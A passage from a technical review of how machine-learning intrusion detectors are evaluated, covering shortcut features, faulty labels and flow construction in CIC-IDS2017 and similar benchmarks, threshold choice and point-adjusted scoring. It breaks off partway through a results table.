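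The port alone does not account for a 97 percent score. On CIC-IDS2017, the port model caught 99.1 percent of the attacks but wrongly flagged 15.4 percent of the leftover benign flows. In 10,000 flows with 20 percent attacks, that would give 1,982 correct alerts and 1,232 false ones, a precision of 62 percent. A full model that includes the port only has to separate attacks from benign flows on the ports that attackers and users share.

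Many published models have had this advantage. D'hooge and colleagues list 29 articles whose models were trained on the destination port, the service column or other identifying fields, or on features derived from them, and they say the list is not exhaustive. One of the 29 used only identifying fields.

### Addresses, source ports and recording times

The other identifying fields are at least as revealing. D'hooge and colleagues found that the source IP address alone was often enough to produce a perfect model, because each machine in a testbed is either an attacker or a victim throughout. Destination addresses gave accuracies from 60 percent to more than 99 percent. Start times gave about 70 percent on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85 percent on the other datasets that include them.

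The source port gave scores of 60 to more than 90 percent, though it should be uninformative because the operating system picks it. One possible reason is that operating systems pick from different ranges. On the researchers' own computers, Linux used ports 32768 to 60999 and Windows used 1025 to 65535. If all the attackers ran Linux and all the victims ran Windows, any source port below 32768 would mark a flow as coming from a victim.

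Roy and Minu show how a model uses timestamps to detect attacks. The makers of their dataset recorded the benign traffic first and then each type of attack in its own time window. Adding timestamps to the traffic statistics raised the macro-F1 of LightGBM, the tree-based model, from 92.58 to 99.28 percent. A decision tree can test whether a flow started between two moments, so it can isolate an attack's window and rule out all the benign traffic recorded outside it. A linear model can only raise or lower its attack score steadily over time, which doesn't help when attack windows are scattered across the recording period, and its macro-F1 stayed at 90.62 percent.

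The largest change was for ARP spoofing, in which an attacker reroutes local traffic through their own machine. All four of Roy and Minu's models detected about 35.6 percent of these flows from traffic statistics alone. With timestamps, LightGBM detected 99.5 percent. The additional 64 points came from information about when the dataset's makers had run the attack.

### Design faults in seven datasets

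Removing addresses, ports and times still leaves dozens of columns that may contain artifacts of the testbed. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) looked for such artifacts in seven datasets: CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ISCX-IDS2012, UNSW-NB15, CTU-13, and the smart-device datasets ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. They grouped the flows of each attack class by port and byte counts, took an example from each group, and found it in the raw packet capture to see what had happened. From this they identified six "design smells", a term adapted from software engineering for signs of a possible fault, and devised an automated measure for each.

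| Fault | Meaning | Automated measure |
|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent feature | One feature identifies the attack but has nothing to do with how it works | Best F1 score of a random forest trained on a single feature |
| Poor diversity | The attack tool ran with one fixed configuration | Average similarity of random pairs of flows within clusters |
| Traffic collapse | The attack failed, for example against a closed port, and left near-identical flows | Largest share, in any cluster, of pairs with a similarity above 0.95 |
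| Artificial diversity | Network trouble makes identical attacks look varied | Rate of retransmitted packets in the raw recording |
| Unclear ground truth | Background services carry an attack label | Share of flows to 14 ports that such services use |
| Wrong label | The label does not match the traffic | Share of flows whose four nearest neighbours mostly have another label |

The similarity of two flows is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors A and B, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), which is 1 when the vectors have the same proportions. A high score on either of the two labelling measures can mean that flows are mislabelled or that the class is hard to separate. Flood and colleagues fitted the list of ports to six datasets and set aside a seventh, CTU-13, as a test case, on which the list gave a false positive rate of about 20 percent.

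The single-feature measure bears most directly on shortcuts. For an attack class C and features F₁, F₂ and so on, it is

HDF(C) = maxᵢ F1(Fᵢ),

where F1(Fᵢ) is the F1 score of a random forest that separates C from the background traffic using only feature Fᵢ. Flood and colleagues give a value for 65 classes. In 38 of them, a single feature reached an F1 score of 0.95 or more, including 9 of the 12 classes measured in CIC-IDS2017 and 10 of the 14 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

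A high value does not prove that the feature is a shortcut, since a flood of packets should be easy to recognise by its packet rate. Flood and colleagues examined the winning features and found few connections to how the attacks work. Their best example is the denial-of-service tool Hulk, which both CIC datasets include. In the 2018 data, the initial TCP window size that the client announces identified Hulk almost perfectly. In the 2017 data, a forest trained on the same feature misclassified every Hulk flow. Window size usually depends on the operating system and its settings, so the 2018 model had probably learned to recognise the attacking machines.

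In UNSW-NB15, TTL again distinguishes the attacks. Together with protocol, it separated them from benign flows with 98 percent accuracy, apparently because the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic. Flood and colleagues also edited these fields in the attack flows to match benign ones, leaving most other features unchanged. Every model they tried then classified the attacks as benign, so the models must have relied heavily on those fields.

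They compared the benchmarks with 12 datasets from ODDS, a public collection for testing general anomaly detection that consists mostly of real-world measurements. Only one of the 12 had a feature that reached an F1 score of 0.95 or more on its own, and counting class by class, the measures flagged problems three times as often in the intrusion data. Three other ODDS datasets reached 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94, so strong single features also occur in data that doesn't come from a testbed. The comparison shows that the intrusion benchmarks are unusually easy, while the evidence that artifacts are the reason comes from inspecting the packet recordings. In his doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) used a different measure of complexity and also found the intrusion benchmarks very simple, even compared with simple benchmarks from other fields.

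LUCID is a neural network that detects DDoS attacks from 100 values per flow, ten features for each of ten packets. When re-run on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017, it had an F1 score of 0.997. Flood and colleagues got the same score with a random forest that used only three values: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. All the denial-of-service attacks in the dataset requested the same web page, Apache's default page, and about 97 percent of the replies were within 1 percent of 11,595 bytes. No benign flow had a reply of that size. Most of the forest's remaining errors were on failed connections, and without those its score was perfect.

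CADE is a system for detecting attack types that were absent from its training data. It was tested on a copy of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that still included the timestamp, and each attack in that dataset occurs in a short time slot. The table gives CADE's F1 scores with each class in turn left out of training, on the original dataset and on a version with corrected labels and features.

| Unseen class | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
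|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0 |
| Hulk | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The timestamp was clearly a shortcut in the original data, where CADE's detection of infiltration fell from almost perfect to almost nothing without it. On the corrected data, CADE detected infiltration and Hulk just as well without the timestamp, so the shortcut had compensated for errors in the data as well as weaknesses in the method. Without the timestamp, CADE failed to detect password guessing in either version of the data.

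Researchers rarely look for these problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the seven datasets, and judged that 28 had assumed that no single feature gave the attacks away. These classifications were partly a matter of judgement, and a second reviewer checked only a quarter of the papers.

### A packet count against Kitsune

Kitsune is an intrusion detector that Mirsky and colleagues built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic reproduces unusual traffic badly, so Kitsune treats a large error as a sign of an attack. It computes 115 features for every packet, feeds them to 12 autoencoders, and passes the results to a final autoencoder.

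Arp and colleagues tested it on a recording that Mirsky's group had published. The recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware infects the network and starts to spread. As a baseline, Arp and colleagues used the boxplot rule, a textbook method for finding outliers. They counted the packets in a sliding window of 10 seconds and ignored everything else. From a stretch of clean traffic they took the first quartile Q₁ (a quarter of the windows have fewer packets), the third quartile Q₃ (a quarter have more), and the distance between them, IQR = Q₃ − Q₁. The two thresholds are

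τ_low = Q₁ − 1.5 · IQR

τ_high = Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR.

Packets are classified as benign if their window contains a number of packets between the thresholds, and as malicious otherwise. If Q₁ is 400 packets and Q₃ is 600, the IQR is 200 and the thresholds are 400 − 300 = 100 and 600 + 300 = 900. A window with either 20 or 3,000 packets would therefore trigger an alert.

| Detector | ROC AUC | Detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.001 | Detection rate with no false positives |
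|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The one-feature rule beat the 115-feature ensemble, and a plot of the packet counts shows why. The attack starts after 74 minutes with a large jump in traffic. All benign activity seems to stop at the same moment, although the other devices are still on the network. Nearly every window after that contains only attack packets, so the rule can flag whole windows without flagging benign traffic. Arp and colleagues suspect that the recording may combine separate observations.

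The experiment shows that a good score on this recording does not justify Kitsune's overhead and complexity, which a comparison with a simple method would have revealed. It does not show that a packet count would detect Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks. The jump in traffic is partly realistic, since infected devices do send many packets as they search for new victims, but its size and the absence of other traffic are not.

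### How to check for shortcuts

The easiest way to check for artifacts is to train a small model on each feature separately and compare the best one with the full detector. If one feature scores nearly as well, the researcher has to explain how it relates to the attack. The check misses shortcuts that need two features together, such as a narrow range of sizes on one port. It also doesn't show that the full model uses the suspicious feature, only that it could.

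Trivial baselines, such as the boxplot rule or the three-value forest, test the benchmark as a whole. For detectors that watch a single computer, the equivalent baseline is an allowlist of activity seen in normal use. If a baseline matches the new detector, the test is too easy to rank them, as with the nearest-neighbour lookup. The match doesn't show which would do better on a harder test.

The most common precaution is to remove identifying fields, but this is also the least complete. In Roy and Minu's experiment, dropping IP and hardware addresses barely changed LightGBM's macro-F1, which went from 88.36 to 88.07 percent. Dropping the ports and protocol details as well raised it to 92.58. They take this as evidence that those fields make models overfit to the testbed, but a four-point gain is weak evidence when the scores vary so much between repetitions. Removing fields had a larger effect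 on DNS beaconing, an attack in which malware checks in with its operator through what look like ordinary website lookups. The detection rate fell from 27.78 percent to zero for every model that had detected any of it, so the models had apparently never learned to recognise the attack from its traffic.

Other columns can also reintroduce identifying information. Some of the articles that D'hooge and colleagues list removed the IP addresses but added statistics computed for each address. Their follow-up, *Discovering non-metadata contaminant features in intrusion detection datasets*, reports that features outside the identifying fields also heavily bias the results.

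Explanation methods estimate which features a trained model's decisions depend on. Arp and colleagues recommend them, but note that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, so researchers should first define what the detector is meant to recognise. They found clear cases of spurious correlations in 20 percent of the 30 security papers they reviewed. They could not tell for some other papers because nobody had tried to explain the model's decisions.

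*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a search for dataset artifacts. The researchers recorded password guessing against a web server, along with normal use, on a California university campus. They trained four kinds of model on this data and tested them on traffic from commercial cloud networks. Then they used Trustee, a tool that approximates a trained model with a small, human-readable decision tree. Each time the tree revealed a shortcut, they changed how they generated the traffic and recorded a new dataset.

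| Campus dataset | Top feature in the tree | F1 on campus data | F1 on cloud networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | TTL | 1.0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second | Server's initial window size | 0.97–1.0 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third | Average segment size | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The first models relied almost entirely on whether the TTL was 63 or less, because nearly all the machines that produced benign traffic had the same TTL on the campus network. After the researchers used more varied machines, the models relied on the window size instead. For the third dataset, the researchers made the attack tool open a new connection for every password and added more kinds of normal use. Scores on campus data fell while scores on other networks rose, as expected when models can no longer rely on artifacts of the dataset.

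Deleting the suspicious TTL column was a poor substitute for new data. Without it, F1 scores on the cloud networks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and one of the four models did slightly worse than before. Models trained on the remaining columns could learn another shortcut, as they did in the second dataset.

The researchers also examined 100 flows with LIME and SHAP, which explain one decision at a time. Both methods ranked the TTL first for every flow. That agrees with the tree, but a feature can be important without being a shortcut, so someone who knows networks still has to judge whether its role makes sense. Even after the third round, when none of the methods revealed an obvious shortcut, the researchers would not guarantee that the models were free of other biases.

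## Errors in how benchmark datasets were built and labelled

Shortcuts such as the destination port come from how researchers set up a testbed. Turning the recorded packets into a table of labelled flows can introduce more problems, because the program that builds the table may have bugs and the labels may be wrong. A model can learn these faults as easily as it learns a shortcut.

CIC-IDS2017 is the best-studied case. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built it after concluding that most of eleven earlier datasets were outdated and unreliable. Its introductory paper had more than 2,300 citations by April 2023, according to *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023). The institute used its own program, CICFlowMeter, to turn the recorded packets into flows with about 80 features each. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen,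 Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports faults in the attacks, flows, features and labels, based on a review of the program's source code and the raw recordings. Its corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 percent of the records.

### Attacks that had little effect

The denial-of-service tool Hulk produced 230,124 flows in CICIDS2017, about 41 percent of the dataset's attack flows. According to Engelen and colleagues, Hulk is meant to make a web server hold each connection open for 110 to 120 seconds, but the version in the testbed asked the server to close each connection after replying, which made the attack ineffective. The label is still right, since someone did launch Hulk, but a working attack would probably produce much longer flows than those in the training data.

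Catillo and colleagues cite tests showing that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and four other public datasets are mostly ineffective against well-configured web servers. Researchers can therefore report detection rates near 100 percent for attacks that would barely disturb a real service.

### Connections cut in two

TCP, the protocol that carries most web and remote-login traffic, closes each direction of a connection separately. Each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has nothing more to send, and the connection ends only when both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a separate flow with the same label as the first.

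These leftover pieces of connections make up 25.9 percent of records in CIC-IDS2017. Password guessing against the file-transfer server had 7,934 flows in the original data and 3,984 after Engelen and colleagues joined the pieces. The fault also caused some attack flows to be labelled benign. When a leftover piece timed out, the program could swap the source and destination of the next flow in the connection, and the labels depended on the source address.

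Whether a flow should end at the first FIN is debatable. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, point out that commercial flow-recording tools usually end a flow there. A detector fed by such a tool would receive similar fragments, so the repaired flows follow the TCP standard more closely but may be less like the output of real monitoring equipment.

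Pekar and Jozsa found negative values in about 1.44 million of the 2.83 million records in CIC-IDS2017, in columns such as flow duration where a negative value makes no sense. The recordings also contain duplicate packets, which inflate packet and byte counts. Lanvin and colleagues had reported these in 2022, and Pekar and Jozsa removed between 3.6 and 6.1 percent of each day's packets by applying the same cleaning. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, also lists duplicated features and incoherent timestamps among the errors that users have reported in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor.

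### Labels based on addresses and times

In CICIDS2017, a flow counts as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during that attack's time slot, regardless of what the flow contained. The published time slots were also imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels.

This rule labels many empty connections as attacks. Apart from port scans, the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 need a working connection over which the attacker sends data. The tools for web password guessing and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) made many attempts over a few connections, so the attacker sent nothing in most of the flows labelled as these attacks. Two out of three connections from the infected machines to the botnet's controller were rejected. Some denial-of-service tools brought the server down, so their later connections failed.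 Engelen and colleagues relabelled all such flows as "attempted".

| Class | Original flows | After joining the pieces | After removing empty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 95,123 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |

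Their table's figure of 447,362 attempted flows is probably a mistake, because it exactly matches the number of flows the benign class lost when they joined the pieces. The attack classes lost only 9,103 flows in the relabelling step.

Engelen and colleagues relabelled failed connections to botnet controllers because a detector that looks at one flow at a time cannot tell whether such a connection belongs to an attack. That is reasonable for the detectors they tested, but it is a choice about what counts as an attack, and it makes the task easier. A failed connection to a controller can still be a useful sign of infection.

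The rule also left an entire attack unlabelled, a port scan on Thursday that Lanvin and colleagues found. Their corrected dataset has 64,185 flows for the scan, while the original Thursday data has only 2,216 attack flows of any kind. Engelen's version missed the scan too.

In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the search to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reported many more errors, both in how the attacks were run and in the features, documentation and labels. The dataset's makers had never released their labelling code, so Liu's group worked out its logic from the data, corrected it and published it with a rebuilt dataset. They recommend releasing labelling code with every dataset. In their code notes, *CNS2022 Code*, they warn that a stray file in the 2018 recordings repeats the previous day's traffic and so produces duplicate flows.

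### The effect on classifiers

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on 75 percent of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as benign. These are its F1 scores on the three versions of the data.

| Class | Original | Pieces joined | Empty attacks relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
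| Infiltration | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Port scan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average weighted by class size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average stayed the same because benign flows and a few large attack classes dominate it. The cross-site scripting and infiltration scores are each based on fewer than ten test flows in the final version, so they are very uncertain.

Two errors affected the botnet score in opposite directions. Joining the pieces lowered the score, because the leftover pieces had been easier to recognise than the attack itself. The model had learned their header lengths and window sizes, which depended on the attack tool. Removing the botnet label from rejected connections then raised the score to 0.99. Before that, the model had been using the packets that signal a refused connection as a sign of botnet traffic.

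Engelen's group took the higher scores as support for the corrected dataset. This is weak evidence, because moving ambiguous flows out of the attack classes would raise the scores whether or not the new labels were better. Their manual inspection of the traffic is stronger evidence.

Other rebuilt versions also gave higher scores. *Network Intrusion Detection*, which introduced LYCOS-IDS2017, reports significant improvements for every algorithm tested. In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), rebuilding the flows with a different tool raised a random forest's F1 from 84.24 to 98.38 percent.

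### Why correction seems to matter in one test and not in another

Pekar and Jozsa said that their results did not confirm the large improvements in the earlier studies. They compared the original data with Engelen's version, Lanvin's version and two of their own, which they built with another flow program, NFStream. They removed addresses and ports and trained a random forest on each day's traffic. When the model classified traffic by attack type, its F1 was above 0.98 on every day in all five versions. They concluded that random forests adapt well to flawed data.

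Their detection rates for attack against benign are less uniform.

| Day | Original | Engelen's version | Lanvin's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 77.2% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Wednesday | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Thursday | 89.0% | 88.1% | 99.9% |
| Friday | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

On Tuesday, the model missed 23 percent of the password-guessing flows in the original data but was 99.3 percent accurate, because only 3 percent of that day's flows were attacks. Engelen's weighted average had not changed either. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which score to use.

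Campos, by contrast, held out whole campaigns and got a best F1 of 0.596 on the original data and 0.949 on Liu's corrected version. The two studies' results differ mostly because they split the data differently. Pekar and Jozsa trained and tested within each day, so flows from the same campaigns were in both the training and test sets. If CICFlowMeter cut up an attack's connections in a particular way, it did so in both sets, and the model could use the resulting pattern. Pekar and Jozsa explain that badly measured flows still have enough statistical regularities to train a classifier.

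Such patterns help much less on an unseen campaign, and wrong labels can reduce detection even more. In the original data, Friday's port scan is labelled as an attack and Thursday's as benign. When Campos held out Friday's scan, the training data contained tens of thousands of scan flows labelled benign and almost none labelled as attacks. His multiclass model detected none of the flows in the merged scan and infiltration class. Those flows are 29 percent of the attacks in the original data, so if his binary model also missed them, they would account for more than half of the attacks it missed. On the corrected data, the multiclass model recognised most of that class.

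The rise from 0.596 to 0.949 reflects other changes besides the corrected labels. Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected dataset, which removed many hard cases. The merged scan and infiltration class also went from two campaigns to three, probably because Thursday's scan was now labelled, so the model could train on one scan and be tested on the other. He also used a different corrected version from the ones that Pekar and Jozsa tested. Neither study ran all the versions under both kinds of split, which would settle how much each change contributes.

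### What a near-perfect score means when labels are wrong

Random labelling errors lower scores. If 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong in ways unrelated to the features, even a perfect detector will reach only 95 percent accuracy. Systematic errors can instead raise scores, because a model can learn them from the training data and then be marked correct for repeating them on the test set.

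Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong and a detector that separates attacks from benign traffic has a measured accuracy of s. If s is higher than 1 − e, the detector must have reproduced at least

(s + e − 1) / e

of the wrong labels. Thursday's unlabelled scan makes up about 18 percent of that day's flows. On Engelen's version of the data, where the scan still counts as benign, the random forest that Pekar and Jozsa trained had an accuracy of 99.99 percent. Assuming the test flows had the same mix, it must have called more than 99.9 percent of the scan flows benign. A detector that classified every flow correctly would have scored only 82 percent.

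The web password guessing class has the opposite error, with benign-looking flows labelled as attacks. After Engelen and colleagues joined the pieces of each flow, only 151 of the 1,365 flows in this class, or 11 percent, carried any data from the attacker. The random forest detected 91 percent of the class, so at least 80 of those 91 percentage points must have come from flows in which the attacker sent no data.

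A near-perfect score on data with many known label errors is thus a warning that the model has learned the errors. Comparing models can help expose this. Pekar and Jozsa found that results from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, varied far more between versions of the dataset than results from the random forest. They suggest that simpler models show the effects of poor data more clearly.

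### Choosing and documenting a version

CIC-IDS2017 now has several corrected versions, and Catillo and colleagues complain that it is hard to keep experiments up to date with them. The corrected versions also have faults. Pekar and Jozsa found single flows with more than 100 FIN or reset packets in both Engelen's and Lanvin's versions. The repaired CICFlowMeter marks a finished connection for removal but keeps adding packets to it until a new connection starts or a time limit passes.

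*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to look for audits of a benchmark before using it and to state the exact release they used. Researchers should also say how they handled the attempted attacks. Engelen's group counted them as benign, while Pekar and Jozsa left them out, so scores from the same corrected data can come from different test sets.

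Catillo and colleagues recommend that makers of new datasets use well-tested extraction tools, base labels on more than start and end times, and fully document the network and its software. They also want a tool that traces each flow record back to its packets, so that others can check what a flow contains. They ask for measurements of how the victim machines performed during each attack, which would have shown early on that some attacks in CIC-IDS2017 had very little effect.

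## Threshold choice and summary scores

Even with clean data and a strict split, two choices that researchers make after training can each give a weak detector a high published score. They set the threshold above which the detector raises an alert, and they choose how to summarize its right and wrong alerts in one number.

### Three ways to set a threshold

A random forest's score for a record is roughly the share of its trees that classify the record as an attack, and the record triggers an alert if that score is above the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so a detector's detection rate depends on the threshold.

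Researchers set the threshold in three main ways:

- **On validation data.** They keep some labelled records out of training, find the threshold that gives the best F1 (or another measure) on those records, and apply it unchanged to the test data.
- **At a fixed false positive rate.** They score a set of benign records and place the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of them exceed it. This needs no examples of attacks, so it suits anomaly detectors.
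- **At the best F1 on the test data.** They try many thresholds on the test data and report the highest F1 they find.

Nobody can use the third method on a live network, because it requires the correct labels for the records the detector is supposed to classify. Arp and colleagues treat it as a form of leakage. It is nevertheless common in time-series anomaly detection, where a program watches a continuous stream of measurements, such as sensor readings from a water plant. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing methods in that field either set the threshold after looking at the test data or use the one with the best F1. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) still describes the search for the best F1 as the standard protocol.

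One could defend the practice as a way to compare how well models separate attacks from normal activity, without penalising a model for a badly placed threshold. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting F1 is an upper limit on what the detector would achieve in use. It also has a floor that depends only on the data. If a share a of the test records are attacks, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of a and a detection rate of 1, so the best F1 can never be lower than

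2a / (1 + a).

With 20 percent attacks the floor is 0.33. With 80 percent, as in the KDD99 training file, it is 0.89.

### What drift does to a fixed threshold

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1 percent, or 10,000 false alarms per million benign records. If traffic changes and benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean. The false positive rate is then 3.4 percent, or about 34,000 false alarms per million.

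The drift does more damage when the threshold is stricter:

| Intended false positive rate | Threshold | Rate after the drift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

Drift in the other direction causes missed attacks. If attack scores have a mean of 3 and the same spread, the threshold of 2.33 catches 75 percent of them. If every score, benign or attack, fell by 1.5, the same threshold would catch only 20 percent. A researcher who picked the threshold on the test data would not notice, because the best threshold would also fall by 1.5 and the F1 would not change.

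Bouke and colleagues found this kind of failure on CIC-IDS2017. They trained LightGBM on flows from Monday to Thursday, froze the model, and ran Friday's 703,000 flows through it in time order. With the default threshold of 0.5, it detected 8 percent of the attack flows. With their full set of features, it also detected 8 percent at the threshold that maximised the detection rate minus the false positive rate on the training data. Yet the ROC AUC was 0.86, so the model ranked most attack flows above most benign ones. During the DDoS flood, it caught at most 0.5 percent of the attacks in any time window. A threshold chosen with Friday's labels would have made the same model look much better.

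Drift is probably not the only cause. About half of Friday's attack flows belong to a port scan, and the flow count suggests that Bouke's group used the original release of the data. Thursday's scan is mislabelled in that release, which would have taught the model that scans are harmless.

### Point adjustment

In time-series data, an attack is a stretch of consecutive moments. Many researchers score detectors on such data with point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If the detector flags any moment of an attack, the researcher counts every moment of that attack as detected before calculating precision, detection rate and F1. The rationale is that one alert during an attack is enough for an operator to act.

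Point adjustment can only raise the score, because it turns missed moments into detected ones and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) adds that two detectors can get equal scores even if one catches every moment of an attack and the other catches only one.

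Long attacks make the effect extreme. Consider a program that flags 1 percent of moments at random, on data where 12 percent of moments belong to attacks and each attack lasts 500 moments. The chance that it flags at least one moment of a given attack is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 percent.

After adjustment, the program's detection rate is therefore 99.3 percent. True positives make up about 11.9 percent of all moments and false positives about 0.9 percent, so its precision is 93 percent and its F1 is 0.96. Without adjustment, its detection rate is 1 percent, its precision 12 percent and its F1 0.02. Choosing the threshold honestly does not prevent this inflation, since the program could decide in advance to flag 1 percent of moments.

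Kim and colleagues tested random scores on five datasets and compared them with seven published detectors. Two of the datasets, SWaT and WADI, come from small-scale water plants where researchers staged attacks. MSL and SMAP contain spacecraft data from NASA, and SMD contains server measurements. Every result uses the threshold that gave the best score.

| Dataset | Share of anomalous moments | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random scores, plain F1 | Best published detector, plain F1 |
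|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.3% | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 5.8% | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 4.2% | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. SMD is the exception because its anomalies are short, averaging 90 time steps, and random scores are less likely to flag a point in a short anomaly. On SWaT, adjusted and plain F1 had a correlation of −0.59 across the published detectors and Kim's own baselines, so detectors with higher adjusted scores tended to have lower plain ones.

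Random scores got a plain F1 within 0.004 of the floor of 2a / (1 + a) on every dataset, so a random program could do no better than flag everything. On MSL, the best published detector beat that floor by less than 0.03. Kim's group also used the size of the sensor readings as the anomaly score, with no model. This got an F1 of 0.239 on MSL, higher than any of the seven detectors, and 0.781 on SWaT, close to the best.

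### What has replaced point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called PA%K, which counts a whole attack as detected only if the detector flags more than K percent of it. With K at 0 this is ordinary point adjustment, and with K at 100 it is the plain F1. To avoid choosing K, they calculate F1 for K from 0 to 100 and take the area under the curve. On SWaT, this area was 0.88 for a trained neural network and 0.41 for random scores. The number of moments counted as detected still jumps at K percent. With K at 20 and an attack of 500 moments, 100 flagged moments count as 100, but 101 count as 500.

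*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes variants that give credit only for a detection within the first few moments of an attack. When one warning per attack is enough, it recommends the composite F-score, which calculates the detection rate over attacks but precision over individual moments. The random program above would still detect 99.3 percent of attacks, but its precision would be 12 percent and its composite score about 0.21.

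Newer measures also have weaknesses. Lyu tested them using detectors with no skill, such as random noise, on 250 series from a public archive. The table shows the share of series on which such a detector came within 10 percent of the best of six real detectors, by the number of random attempts it had.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alerts close in time to an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
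| VUS-ROC (a version of ROC AUC that tolerates small timing errors) | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR (the same idea, based on precision and detection rate) | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A single random run rarely scored well on any of these measures, but keeping the best of several runs inflated affiliation F1 and the ROC-based measures much more than the others. Lyu therefore recommends VUS-PR or another measure based on precision, and asks researchers to report a single run or say how many they tried. No measure resisted this inflation on every benchmark. On one further benchmark, the best of 41 random attempts came close to the real detectors on VUS-PR in 25 percent of series. None of the six benchmarks was an industrial attack dataset, so the exact percentages may not carry over to SWaT or WADI.

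Tests on industrial data also cast doubt on affiliation F1. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, ran five published detectors on SWaT alongside a program that raised alerts at random half the time. Affiliation F1 ranked the random program above two of the detectors.

Lamberts and colleagues also found that one long attack can dominate scores that count every moment equally. In SWaT, a single attack accounts for 63 percent of all attack moments, so a detector that catches only that attack has a detection rate of 63 percent, while one that misses only that attack has a rate of 37 percent. They therefore recommend using several measures, including the number of separate attacks detected, and plotting the alerts on a timeline. The plot showed that one detector with good scores kept raising brief false alarms.

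Practice has only partly changed. Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection published up to 2021. Of the measures used, 89.8 percent treated each record separately, and only 16 papers used the newer measures designed for time series. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports three measures it describes as widely adopted: point-adjusted F1, plain F1 and the area under the PA%K curve. It acknowledges that point-adjusted F1 can overestimate performance.

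### Averages that hide missed attacks

Researchers often report one F1 score averaged over several classes. Macro-F1 counts every class equally, whereas weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the records, so the largest class, usually benign traffic, affects the score most.

Bouke and colleagues tested how much weighted F1 can hide a model's failure to detect attacks. They trained LightGBM and a random forest on CIC-IDS2017 with all Bot and Infiltration attack flows removed, then tested the models on 182,177 benign flows, 157 Bot flows and 2 Infiltration flows. They did this with three sets of features: ordinary flow statistics, entropy features derived from those statistics, and both together.

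| Model and features | Weighted F1 | Detection rate | False positive rate | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, ordinary | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.06% | 0.76 |
| LightGBM, entropy | 0.978 | 0.000 | 4.08% | 0.62 |
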